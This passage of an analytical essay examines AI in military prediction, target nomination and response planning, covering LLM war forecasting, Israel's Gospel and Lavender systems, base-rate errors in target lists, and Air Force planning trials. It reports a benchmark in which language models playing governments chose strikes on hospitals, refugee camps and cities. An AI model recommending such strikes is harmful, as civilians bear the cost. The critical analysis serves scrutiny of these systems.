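In later games, reported by Kott and Milks (2016) in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, the commander started with information on only 20 to 25 per cent of the enemy. They measured error as the radius around the estimated positions that contained half of the real ones. For 60 per cent of RAID's estimates the radius was 76 metres or less, against 115 metres for the staff's. This is a real advantage in finding hidden fighters, though the measure excludes the half of the enemy that the estimates located worst. It also covers only the insurgents' current positions. Kott and Milks don't give a score for predicting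 the insurgents' next moves under concealment, which is the skill needed for the launcher problem.

### Language models and real conflicts

Testing language models on past wars is hard because a model may have read about the outcome during training, and telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work reliably. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) avoided this problem in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* by testing five models on the Iran war, which began after all five were trained. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave the models only news published before each one, and asked 42 questions about what would happen.

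The score is 1 minus the average gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If a model gives 80 per cent and the event happens, the gap is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. The models averaged 0.72, whereas answering 50 per cent to every question would score 0.50. They did best on economic effects such as gas prices, at 0.79. They averaged 0.67 on political signalling and on whether the war would spread to new countries or cross new thresholds. They averaged only 0.55 on the three questions for 3 March, about whether more countries would join or send in troops and whether Iran would do more for Hezbollah.

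The score rewards overconfidence, a flaw that matters for anyone choosing a model. If a model estimates that an event is 70 per cent likely, its expected gap is 0.42 if it reports that figure, but only 0.30 if it reports 100 per cent. Li, Li and Zhou recognise that bold estimates can inflate a result, and they treat the numbers as secondary to the reasoning.

The models' reasoning was often good. Several identified, for example, the difficulty of securing nuclear material with an air campaign alone. The most instructive case is 27 February, the day before the first strikes. Reports of progress in talks in Geneva led GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash to treat the American build-up mainly as leverage and to favour a diplomatic outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave diplomacy a much lower chance, reasoning that the build-up had created its own momentum. That call was correct, but it doesn't show that Claude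 is the better forecaster, and Claude scored lowest of the five models on the 3 March questions, at 0.35.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) reports worse results from older models. Nemkova tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on 660 cases from 22 countries. Given only the country and the period, the models had to predict whether deaths in the next 30 days would exceed 130 per cent of the recent level. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least English-language news coverage, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from the most heavily covered countries, so it missed all five escalations there, including Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into violent and calm ones instead of forecasting.

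A simple statistical model with no information about which country it was assessing did better than both language models. It used 11 figures, such as recent deaths and whether they were rising, and scored 0.40 overall on a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms. Llama scored 0.37, GPT-4o 0.33, and a rule of always predicting escalation also 0.33. The comparison is a little unfair, because the statistical model was given recent death tolls and the language models weren't. But when Nemkova gave them three months of event counts, their overall scores fell to 0.25 and 0.17. Newer models may well use such data better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model has used the evidence it was given.

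Splitting the work among several models may help. *ThinkTank-ME* (Li, Bin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of models acting as different regional experts forecast Middle East events better than a single model.

Experiments in which language models play national leaders in a crisis measure how the models choose to act, not how well they predict what an adversary will do.

### Why tournament results don't carry over

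In a forecasting tournament, people or models put probabilities on public questions, such as whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by June. ForecastBench, a 2024 paper that tested language models on such questions, found that they did substantially worse than expert human forecasters. Models have improved since, so the gap may have narrowed or closed. But even a model that beat every human in such a tournament might be poor at predicting what the launcher crew will do tonight.

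Whoever writes a forecasting tournament's question has already done part of the forecaster's work. A forecaster who reads "Will the brigade cross at the ford by Friday?" knows that the ford matters, whereas a staff officer has to think of the ford unprompted. The forecasts also cover larger areas and longer periods than a commander's decisions do. Nemkova's statistical model caught all five escalations that GPT-4o missed, though it also raised about 17 false alarms. But a commander correctly warned that Israel faced a violent month in October 2023 still wouldn't have known which stretch of fence to defend, or on which morning.

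Tournament forecasters can spend days reading a lot of public reporting, while a targeting cell may have four minutes and a blurred radar image. Few of the people whose actions they forecast are trying to deceive them. Tournament scores are also averages, so a forecaster who is right about many slow-moving questions can score well despite being wrong about a surprise attack, which may be the only question that matters to a military staff.

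A tactical test would need predictions of where opponents will be and when, made from realistic sensor data while those opponents hide and mislead. RAID's later games are old, but they come closer to this than any tournament.

### Too few wars, and opponents who adapt

Software that recognises vehicles learns from millions of labelled images, but there have been far too few invasions to train a model the same way. Even for small battles, Kott and Milks found very few real cases with good enough data on where the enemy had been, so they used wargames. Data on conflict also tend to consist of long quiet stretches and sudden bursts. Huang and Hampton (2025), in *Forecasting Geopolitical Events with a Sparse Temporal Fusion Transformer*, found that this makes a standard deep-learning model unreliable for long-range forecasts. Their combined model predicted the timing and size of the bursts better,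 but it forecasts event counts drawn from news reports, which don't reveal a brigade commander's intentions.

The scarcity of past attacks also makes the prior hard to check. If the true chance of attack is 5 per cent, 20 mobilisations will pass without an attack about 36 per cent of the time. If it is 1 per cent, that happens about 82 per cent of the time. A country that has watched 20 peaceful mobilisations therefore can't tell which figure is right, yet the estimate after one sighting is 4 per cent if the prior is 1 per cent and 17 per cent if it is 5.

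The opponent can also change the other numbers. Suppose the neighbour learns that analysts count shells, and starts piling them up in 80 per cent of its exercises as well. A sighting then leaves the estimate at 5 per cent, where it began. If the neighbour instead hides the shells in half of the real preparations that would have shown them, the estimate after a sighting is less than 10 per cent. In both cases the analysts may keep using the old figures, because nothing on the screen shows that they are out of date.

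This can happen even when an opponent doesn't intend to deceive. A launcher crew that realises a satellite passes at 6:10 will move at 6:30, and last month's pattern of life will be out of date. Leaders who read about how Khamenei died have good reason to vary their routines. Opponents are likely to abandon a pattern sooner the more successfully a force uses it against them.

Deliberate deception is worse because the opponent can influence which mistakes the software makes. Kott and Milks note that an enemy who hides some facts and displays false ones can cause errors that the enemy can partly foresee and exploit. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* applies this to current decision support systems, where an opponent can plant forged documents and synthetic images in the commercial and public sources that feed them. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail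 in future algorithmic warfare* argues that such weaknesses are not new in kind, but that the consequences grow once an alliance depends on the systems. That seems right, since armies have long built dummy tanks, but a dummy that fools one observer does less damage than one that enters a database every headquarters uses for its forecasts.

### Predictions that nobody can score

Suppose the software gives a 70 per cent chance that the launcher will fire tonight, and an aircraft destroys it at nine o'clock. Nobody will ever know whether the crew would have fired. The same uncertainty arises without a strike if the defenders visibly reinforce the river and the brigade goes home. The forecast may have been right and the reinforcement may have deterred the attack, or no attack may have been coming.

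When commanders destroy a launcher because a model predicted it would fire, no one can check whether it would have fired. Commanders act on the predictions that worry them most, so the ones left to score are mainly those they considered less urgent or less believable. A model can look well calibrated on these and be badly wrong about the cases that lead to strikes. If engineers then retrain it on a log that counts every destroyed launcher as a correct prediction, it will learn that its alarms are always right.

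A cut-off date creates a milder version of the problem. Li, Li and Zhou gave events at least a week to happen and counted the rest as not having occurred, but they note that some of those may just not have happened yet. Similarly, a forecast that a launcher will fire "tonight" is scored as wrong if it fires at dawn, even though the people it fires at would consider the forecast right.

Staff can partly get around this problem by scoring the predicted steps that come before the response, such as whether the fuel lorry arrived when the software said it would. Prisoners and captured orders sometimes reveal the plan afterwards. Wargames provide the clearest evidence, because the organisers can ask the players what they intend. In the RAID games, both commanders described their general plan to the referees beforehand, so there was a record of what the insurgents intended even if the other side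 then prevented it.

### The case for predicting anyway

A commander has to predict what the enemy will do. Sending the only drone to the northern road is a bet that the enemy will use it. So software has to be compared with the people who would otherwise make the predictions, and they are not very good at this either. RAID's human experts missed six of nine feints even though they had complete information. Participants said RAID's strength was keeping track of every team, while a single dramatic event could absorb the staff's attention.

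Numerical forecasts also make errors easier to find. When an officer writes that an attack is "likely", one reader may take it to mean 55 per cent and another 90, and the officer can claim to have been right almost whatever happens. A forecast of 70 per cent can go into a log with the date, the evidence and a definition of what would count as an attack.

Staff can then score the log by squaring the gap between each probability and the outcome. This is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Squaring the gap removes the incentive to overstate confidence that the plain gap creates. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Listing the predictions that led to action separately would at least stop anyone from counting them as successes. If the software's 70 per cent forecasts in the rest of the log come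 true only half the time, the officer watching the barn has grounds to treat tonight's 70 per cent as closer to 50.

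## Proposing targets and ranking them

Staff have to nominate the launcher as a target before anyone can strike it, however likely it is to fire tonight. They first collect the radar detection, the drone footage, the informant's report and the forecast in one file. They then assign the launcher to a class of targets their force may attack, such as mobile missile launchers, and rank it against everything else on the list.

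*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can use Maven and its language model to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Some classes of target leave a lot for people to decide. One is Iran's "industrial base", on which the White House counted 1,450 strikes. A missile battery is plainly military, but whether an army may attack a factory depends on what the factory makes and who uses it.

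A ranking also depends on which factors staff count. Suppose they give an enemy headquarters 10 points, the launcher 8 and a fuel depot 5. The headquarters ranks first on value, but the launcher ranks first once urgency is counted, because it may leave in half an hour and the headquarters will still be there tomorrow. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that the truck is a launcher, its expected value drops to 4 points, below the depot. If the list omits this doubt, the aircraft would still go to the barn. Points can't settle whether a strike is lawful either, so staff need to verify that the truck is military before its rank matters. The top-ranked target may also not be worth striking, since a ranking puts something first even when there are no good targets.

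### Launchers and people

A launcher is a target by its nature, and a drone with a good camera can usually identify one by its launch tube and the mechanism that raises it. A person who is not in uniform or carrying a weapon is a target only if they belong to an armed group or take part in the fighting, and a camera can rarely show either. Software has to infer membership from contacts, movements and messages. In the Airwars story, the evidence against Christo includes six phone calls to soldiers in two weeks, but the soldiers' brother or landlord might have made as many.

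As Human Rights Watch (2024) points out, the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, but a system that scores a whole population treats everyone as a possible fighter to some degree.

The best-documented systems for both kinds of target are Israeli. Israel used them in Gaza after 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory, led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel.

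### The Gospel and the target bank

The Israeli military calls its database of targets the target bank. According to The Washington Post, analysts traditionally had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) speeds up the analysts' work. It uses hundreds of algorithms to search a central store of intercepted messages, satellite images and other intelligence for tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging around buried rockets. A former officer said the tools cut a week of such work to 30 minutes.

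In November 2023 the Israeli military announced that the Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that year that the army once created 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes him, but also reports that Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in 51 days in 2014. The army must therefore have been able to find more than 50 targets a year before the new system, and Kochavi was probably counting only certain kinds of target.

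The magazine's sources, current and former intelligence staff, sorted the targets into four groups: tunnels, the homes of suspected fighters, ordinary military targets such as launch pits, and "power targets" such as high-rises. They said the army struck power targets mainly to put pressure on civilians. By the military's own figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets from the first five days were power targets, though the military said every attack had a legitimate military target.

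Unlike a launch pit, a fighter's home looks like any other home from the air. It is on the target list because of who lives there, so if software wrongly marks a man as a fighter, his family's building can become a target too.

### Lavender and the dispute over it

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister publication Local Call, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. They said that Lavender rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a fighter for Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections and judged 90 per cent correct. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Four sources said that Lavender marked up to 37,000 people. One officer, whom the magazine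 calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each, only to confirm that the target was a man, a check that can't catch a male civilian marked by mistake.

The military rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of confirmed fighters whom the army could attack. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that the army used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Days later, a military spokesman publicly defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information (UPI, 2024). The dispute is therefore about what Lavender does and how officers used it.

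The Israeli army's denial that it uses any predictive system is hard to believe. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

Later reporting confirmed much of the magazine's account. Three people described the scores to The Washington Post. Two said that at the start of the war the army cut the human-derived intelligence needed to back up a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. But the newspaper found that vetting a target from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours, so 20 seconds was not the norm everywhere.

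The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and found the same unevenness (Kingsley, 2024, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*). It reported that some officers confirmed a man as a fighter only after overhearing him discuss his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The newspaper describes Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the military's description. Most likely, the written rules required a check and some units skipped it under pressure.

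RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders can't fully judge these claims without access to the systems. The magazine's sources differ on timing. Some said approval to adopt the lists came about two weeks into the war, while another said the mass bombing of junior fighters lasted only the first week or two. If both are right, Lavender's lists may have led directly to strikes on junior fighters for only a short time. The figure of 37,000 counts people marked, and none of these accounts gives the number Israel then attacked.

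The missing error rate can't be calculated from the death toll. Irish Examiner's *Revealed* reports that in May 2025 an Israeli intelligence database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, when the overall toll had reached 53,000. The other 83 per cent would include men wrongly marked as fighters, but also bystanders, people killed in ground fighting, and any fighters the database didn't name.

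### Why a small error rate can produce a bad list

Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. A system finds 90 per cent of the fighters, or 27,000 people. It wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the other 970,000 adults, but that adds 9,700 people. The list contains 36,700 names, and 26 per cent of them are not fighters.

An officer with a flagged name on the screen needs the 26 per cent, not the 1 per cent. As with the live shells that might signal an attack, the answer depends on the prior, which here is the base rate, the share of fighters in the population. With the same system and fewer fighters, the list gets much worse:

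| Fighters among 1,000,000 adults | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of the list who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 3,000 | 2,700 | 9,970 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |

Staff measured Lavender's reported 10 per cent error rate on a sample of people the system had already selected, so it is the kind of figure the officer needs and should be compared with the 26 per cent. To reach 10 per cent while still finding 27,000 fighters, the system in the example could wrongly flag only about 3,000 civilians. That limit, 0.3 per cent of all the civilians, is a demanding standard for software that works from phone records and social contacts.

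Even if the 10 per cent error rate is right, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of 37,000 people. A random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points either way, so the true number could be from about 2,400 to 5,000. The sample also can't show how many fighters Lavender missed.

If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people Lavender flagged were fighters, it correctly identified 33,300. That is more than Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership in Gaza, which +972 Magazine reported in 2023 as about 30,000. Islamic Jihad's fighters may account for the difference, or the estimate may have been too low. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes an Israeli list of 47,653 names that, according to the article's sources, came from the groups' own documents. Whoever checked the sample may also have used a broad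 definition of a fighter.

### Who counted as a fighter

A system like Lavender learns from data about people already labelled. Human Rights Watch says the tool in the 2023 presentation used positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give the software a group of known or suspected fighters, the positives, and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. The software looks for characteristics common among the positives, then searches for them in the larger group. Since nobody has confirmed that anyone in that group is a civilian, engineers can't simply count the civilians the system flags by mistake.

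Who Lavender flags therefore depends on who was in its training data. A source who worked with the team that trained it told +972 Magazine that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider fighters. Civil defence workers do rescue work, so they might call colleagues at all hours and travel towards places that Israel has just bombed. If the software learns to associate this behaviour with fighters, it will flag other people who do the same, including some with no connection to Hamas.

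Loose labels also distort the accuracy check. Suppose a sample of 300 selected people contains 30 clear mistakes and 45 rescue workers. Staff who count the rescue workers as Hamas will report 90 per cent accuracy, and staff who don't will report 75 per cent. The magazine describes its 90 per cent figure as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing, so the figure may have this problem.

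Good labels can also go out of date. A book by Unit 8200's commander lists frequent changes of phone or address among the features that could raise a person's rating. In peacetime, such changes might help identify people in hiding. But by late November 2023, about 1.7 million of Gaza's 2.3 million people had fled their homes, so a new address did little to distinguish someone in hiding. It is unclear from the public accounts whether engineers adjusted for this.

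The phone may lead to the wrong person. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. In such a case, the software could correctly identify the phone's original owner as a Hamas member, and the bomb would still kill somebody else.

### The demand for more targets

Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that Israel's air force had no targets of military value left after three weeks of strikes in the 2014 war and 10 days in the 2021 war. Kingsley cites 11 officers and officials who said that in 2023 it used up much of its vetted list within days. Five officers said many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets each day. A member of the army's target-production unit had told +972 that staff felt judged by how many targets they generated.

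The quickest way to meet such a demand with a scoring system is to lower the threshold. B. said this happened on days when no targets remained above the usual rating and superiors were shouting "Bring us more targets". He said that when the definition of a Hamas operative became broader, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

The people a lower threshold adds to the list are much less likely to be fighters than those on the list as a whole. Suppose that, in the earlier example, lowering the threshold raises the share of fighters found from 90 to 95 per cent and the share of civilians flagged from 1 to 3 per cent. The list grows from 36,700 people to 57,600, about half of them civilians. Of the 20,900 people added, 19,400, or 93 per cent, are civilians. An officer who still relies on an accuracy figure from before the change will greatly overestimate how many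 of the added people are fighters.

This demand came from orders rather than from the software. On 7 October 2023 the Israeli military authorised mid-ranking officers to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, according to Kingsley. That order made potential targets of tens of thousands of people, most of whom Israel had never tracked individually. Without the software, the military would have run out of names sooner, but a force with the same software and stricter orders could have kept the threshold high or used the scores only to decide whom to investigate.

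### The case for treating nominations as leads

Defenders of these systems argue that analysts use a nomination only to decide where to look. RUSI similarly says that Maven's algorithms don't turn raw data into finished, approved targets. On this view, a list that is 26 per cent wrong can still be very useful, because an analyst who picked adults at random would find a fighter only 3 per cent of the time.

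This is a good argument if the analysts investigate. If they reject 80 per cent of the false positives in the example and mistakenly reject 5 per cent of the fighters, the share of non-fighters on the list falls from 26 to 7 per cent. If they remove only women, and women make up a fifth of the false positives, it falls to 22 per cent. The analysts' evidence also has to be new. If Lavender flagged a man because of his phone contacts and the analyst confirms the rating by looking at the same contacts, the analyst is making the same mistake as someone who counts one informant's report twice.

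Checking targets properly takes a lot of time. The Washington Post reports that Israel's target centre has a staff of about 300. If all of them did nothing but vet targets for eight hours a day, they would need less than a day to get through a list of 36,700 names at three minutes a name, and about 76 days at five hours a name. An intelligence officer who defended the use of Lavender told +972 Magazine that junior fighters weren't worth the staff time and that the army had to live with the errors.

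Defenders also point out that people make mistakes without AI. Hand-built databases go out of date, and an exhausted analyst may see what he expects to see. B., who had lost people in the Hamas attack, said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious point, and the tools should be compared with the analysts Israel actually had in October 2023. The military told the Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. The article gives no figures to support this. Its one direct comparison is an internal audit that, according to two sources, found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer.

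A system with a lower error rate than human analysts can still wrongly list more people if it nominates far more. If analysts working by hand nominate 50 people with a 20 per cent error rate, they wrongly list 10. A system that nominates 37,000 with a 10 per cent error rate wrongly lists 3,700.

Commanders could demand more evidence for nominations that began with an algorithm's score, but only if they knew which ones those were. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior Israeli commanders didn't indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One doubted that even the people writing the reports knew.

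## Recommending a response

A commander who accepts the launcher as a target still has to choose a response, such as a strike, jamming, or preparing to shoot down whatever the launcher fires. Armed forces use the term "countermeasures", or in some documents "mitigations", for steps that reduce the effect of a predicted enemy action.

Software now helps choose a response in two ways. It can pair the available means with targets or threats, for example by assigning aircraft to the sites they should attack. It can also draft a whole course of action, which adds everything the pairing needs to succeed, such as a tanker to refuel the aircraft, a jammer to disrupt the radars along the route, and a timetable for all of them. Pairing can be stated exactly as a math problem, so it is the clearest example of how a system can calculate correctly and still give bad advice.

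### The assignment problem

Operations researchers call the pairing task the weapon-target assignment problem. In the defender's version, several missiles are on their way and there are only so many interceptors. Each missile i has a value Vᵢ, the damage it would do if it got through. Interceptor j has a probability pᵢⱼ of stopping missile i. The defenders set xᵢⱼ to 1 if they fire interceptor j at missile i and to 0 if they don't, and they can fire each interceptor only once. They want the choice that minimises

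Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ)

The product is the chance that every interceptor fired at missile i misses, which is the chance that the missile survives. The defenders multiply each missile's value by this chance, add up the results, and choose the pairing of interceptors with missiles that gives the lowest total.

Suppose two interceptors, each 70 per cent effective, face missiles worth 10 and 6:

| Pairing | Loss from the first missile | Loss from the second missile | Expected loss |
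|---|---|---|---|
| One interceptor each | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Both at the first | 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Both at the second | 10 | 6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.54 | 10.54 |

The defenders should fire one interceptor at each missile. But suppose the second missile is heading for a port, and the prediction software wrongly predicts that it will land in empty fields and values the potential loss at 1. The calculated expected loss is then 3.3 if they fire one interceptor at each missile and 1.9 if they fire both at the first. The system recommends firing both at the first, which raises the real expected loss from 4.8 to 6.9. An officer who checks only the arithmetic won't find the error, because it is in the prediction.

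The recommendation changes when the estimated value of the second missile falls below 3. An estimate of 4 is a third too low but leaves the recommendation unchanged, while estimates of 2.9 and 1 lead to the same wrong recommendation. A prediction model's average error is therefore a poor guide to how often it will cause a wrong recommendation. Showing the officer the threshold would help more, because he or she could then ask whether the second missile might be worth more than 3.

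The formula also assumes that interceptors fail independently. If the same decoy would divert both, the second adds nothing, and firing both at the first missile leaves an expected loss of 9. The formula also ignores later attacks. Firing at the missile worth 6 saves 4.2 points on average, while keeping that interceptor for a later missile worth 10 would save an average of 7 if one came. Holding it back makes sense if the chance of such a missile is above 60 per cent, and that chance must also be predicted.

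Software is still useful here because the number of possible assignments grows so quickly. There are four ways to assign two interceptors to two missiles, and ten billion ways to assign ten to ten.

The Maven demonstrations that CSIS describes rank the available aircraft for one selected target. The best aircraft for that target may also be the only one that can reach a second target in time, so choosing the top option for each target in turn can give a worse result than planning the strikes together.

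### What the DASH experiments found

The U.S. Air Force has published figures on both tasks from a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which began in April 2025. It claimed that AI made planning seven times faster in the first one, with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The later events produced more detail:

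| Event | Task | People without the tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% usable | Under 1 minute, 97% usable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Both of these, plus suggesting what could be done about a target | 1 assignment in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 in the same time, share usable not published |

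In DASH 2, an Air Force experiment, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Pentagon's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. That is about 300 solutions per problem, more than anyone can compare, so whatever ranks them largely determines what a commander sees. The Pentagon said the software's accuracy was "on par" with people's, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

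Major General Robert Claude was more cautious, telling reporters that the fast options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example, in which the software proposed an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. This doesn't contradict the official claim, since people also make mistakes, but such an error is easy to miss in a plan that otherwise looks sensible.

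Checking for such errors takes up much of the time saved. Breaking Defense calculated that the software produced options 400 times faster than people did. If an officer spends one minute checking each of the ten options, the software is only about five times faster, assuming the human staff's options need no second check.

DASH 3 produced the most impressive result. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 per cent of the courses of action from the best of several tools were "viable" and tactically valid. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* takes this to mean that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the available forces. But a fair comparison would compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team.

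The test conditions also favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately given the human planners unfamiliar problems under time pressure (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). The planners received about 20 pages of background, which some forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing this work as the data changed.

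The simulation didn't fully include weather, the factor behind General Claude's example. Henley reports that staff added its effects, such as a closed airfield or a delay, by hand. So the 97 per cent figure doesn't show that the developers had fixed the earlier problem. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which is probably a better guide to how a staff would use them.

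The May 2026 event, MASH, combined the tasks. Henley explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that one tool suggested possible actions against a target, another ranked ways to carry them out, and a third added the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia said his team could now finish five or six assignments in the time one had taken a week earlier. Some of that gain may have come from a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said analysis of the data was continuing.

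Errors can build up when tools feed one another. If three tools are each right 97 per cent of the time, independently, and nobody catches the mistakes, all three are right 91 per cent of the time. At the same rate, a plan would get through all 13 steps of the Air Force's model of battle management without an error only about 67 per cent of the time. Ohlund said after DASH 3 that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. By September 2026, officers were describing the DASH series as a route for moving proven tools onto classified networks, according to *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026).

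### Thunderforge and campaign planning

Thunderforge is meant for the staffs that plan whole campaigns, whereas DASH deals with problems that a crew must solve within an hour. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced Thunderforge in March 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the AI company Scale AI won the prototype contract and would use Anduril's Lattice and Microsoft's language-model technology. The first users would be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) reports that the unit didn't disclose the contract's value.

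beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* quotes a description of the design from the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Several AI agents criticise a war plan from the viewpoint of different parts of the armed forces and look for weaknesses that the planners missed. The Indo-Pacific command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, when the project was still at an early stage.

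In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on Scale AI's blog, Tadross and Jonker (2026) say that American war plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. They want AI agents to test a plan by running thousands of simulations overnight. This could expose weaknesses that a tired staff would miss. But a thousand simulations that all assume the enemy has 40 launchers are no help if it has 60, so planners would have to vary the assumptions as well as the moves.

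The best-known performance figure comes from Scale AI's marketing. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises a 36 per cent cut in planning time. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary that covers the same promotion, makes the narrower claim that an unnamed defence research organisation found that teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis is the early stage in which a staff works out what its orders require. If it takes two days of a ten-day planning process, the saving is about 7 per cent of the total.

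Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, according to War on the Rocks. It leaves target selection to people. The U.S. Army is experimenting with software called COA-GPT. The Army's article *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) presents the software as a way to speed up battlefield planning.

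### Red Lines and Grey Zones

A plan can stay within every limit on fuel and forces and still be unlawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites projects such as Thunderforge as a reason to test what language models would choose to attack. Thunderforge is expected to eventually draft operational plans and orders.

In each simulation, six invented countries fought an air war over 14 turns, with the same model making the decisions for all six. Each turn, a country could choose up to three of 30 possible actions. Fifteen of these were strikes, five each on military targets, civilian targets, and dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The civilian targets were a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. There were 30 simulations per model, ten each set in the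 South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian-target strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 may have chosen a civilian target only about once in 70 actions. An official who spot-checked 20 of its choices would have about a 75% chance of seeing no such strike, so finding a fault like this takes many long runs.

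The models' choices also became more harmful as the fighting went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian strike an estimated death toll based on three past attacks of the same kind, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that a single-question test would not have shown.

The choice of model mattered more than the region. However, only the gap between Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 was statistically reliable for the number of strikes on civilian targets. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model is partly a choice about legal and moral risk. If so, the Pentagon's switch away from Claude in Maven may have changed which targets and responses the platform tends to suggest, as well as how well it summarises reports.

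These rates don't predict what Maven or Thunderforge would do. The models were playing governments rather than advising a targeting staff, and newer models have since replaced all three. Drinkall acknowledges that offering strikes as half the options may have encouraged aggression, and there was no human group for comparison. The civilian targets were also clearly labeled, so the benchmark can't detect whether a model that would never choose "Civilian Hospital" might still recommend bombing a hospital that a database lists as a barracks.

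### Civilian harm as a constraint

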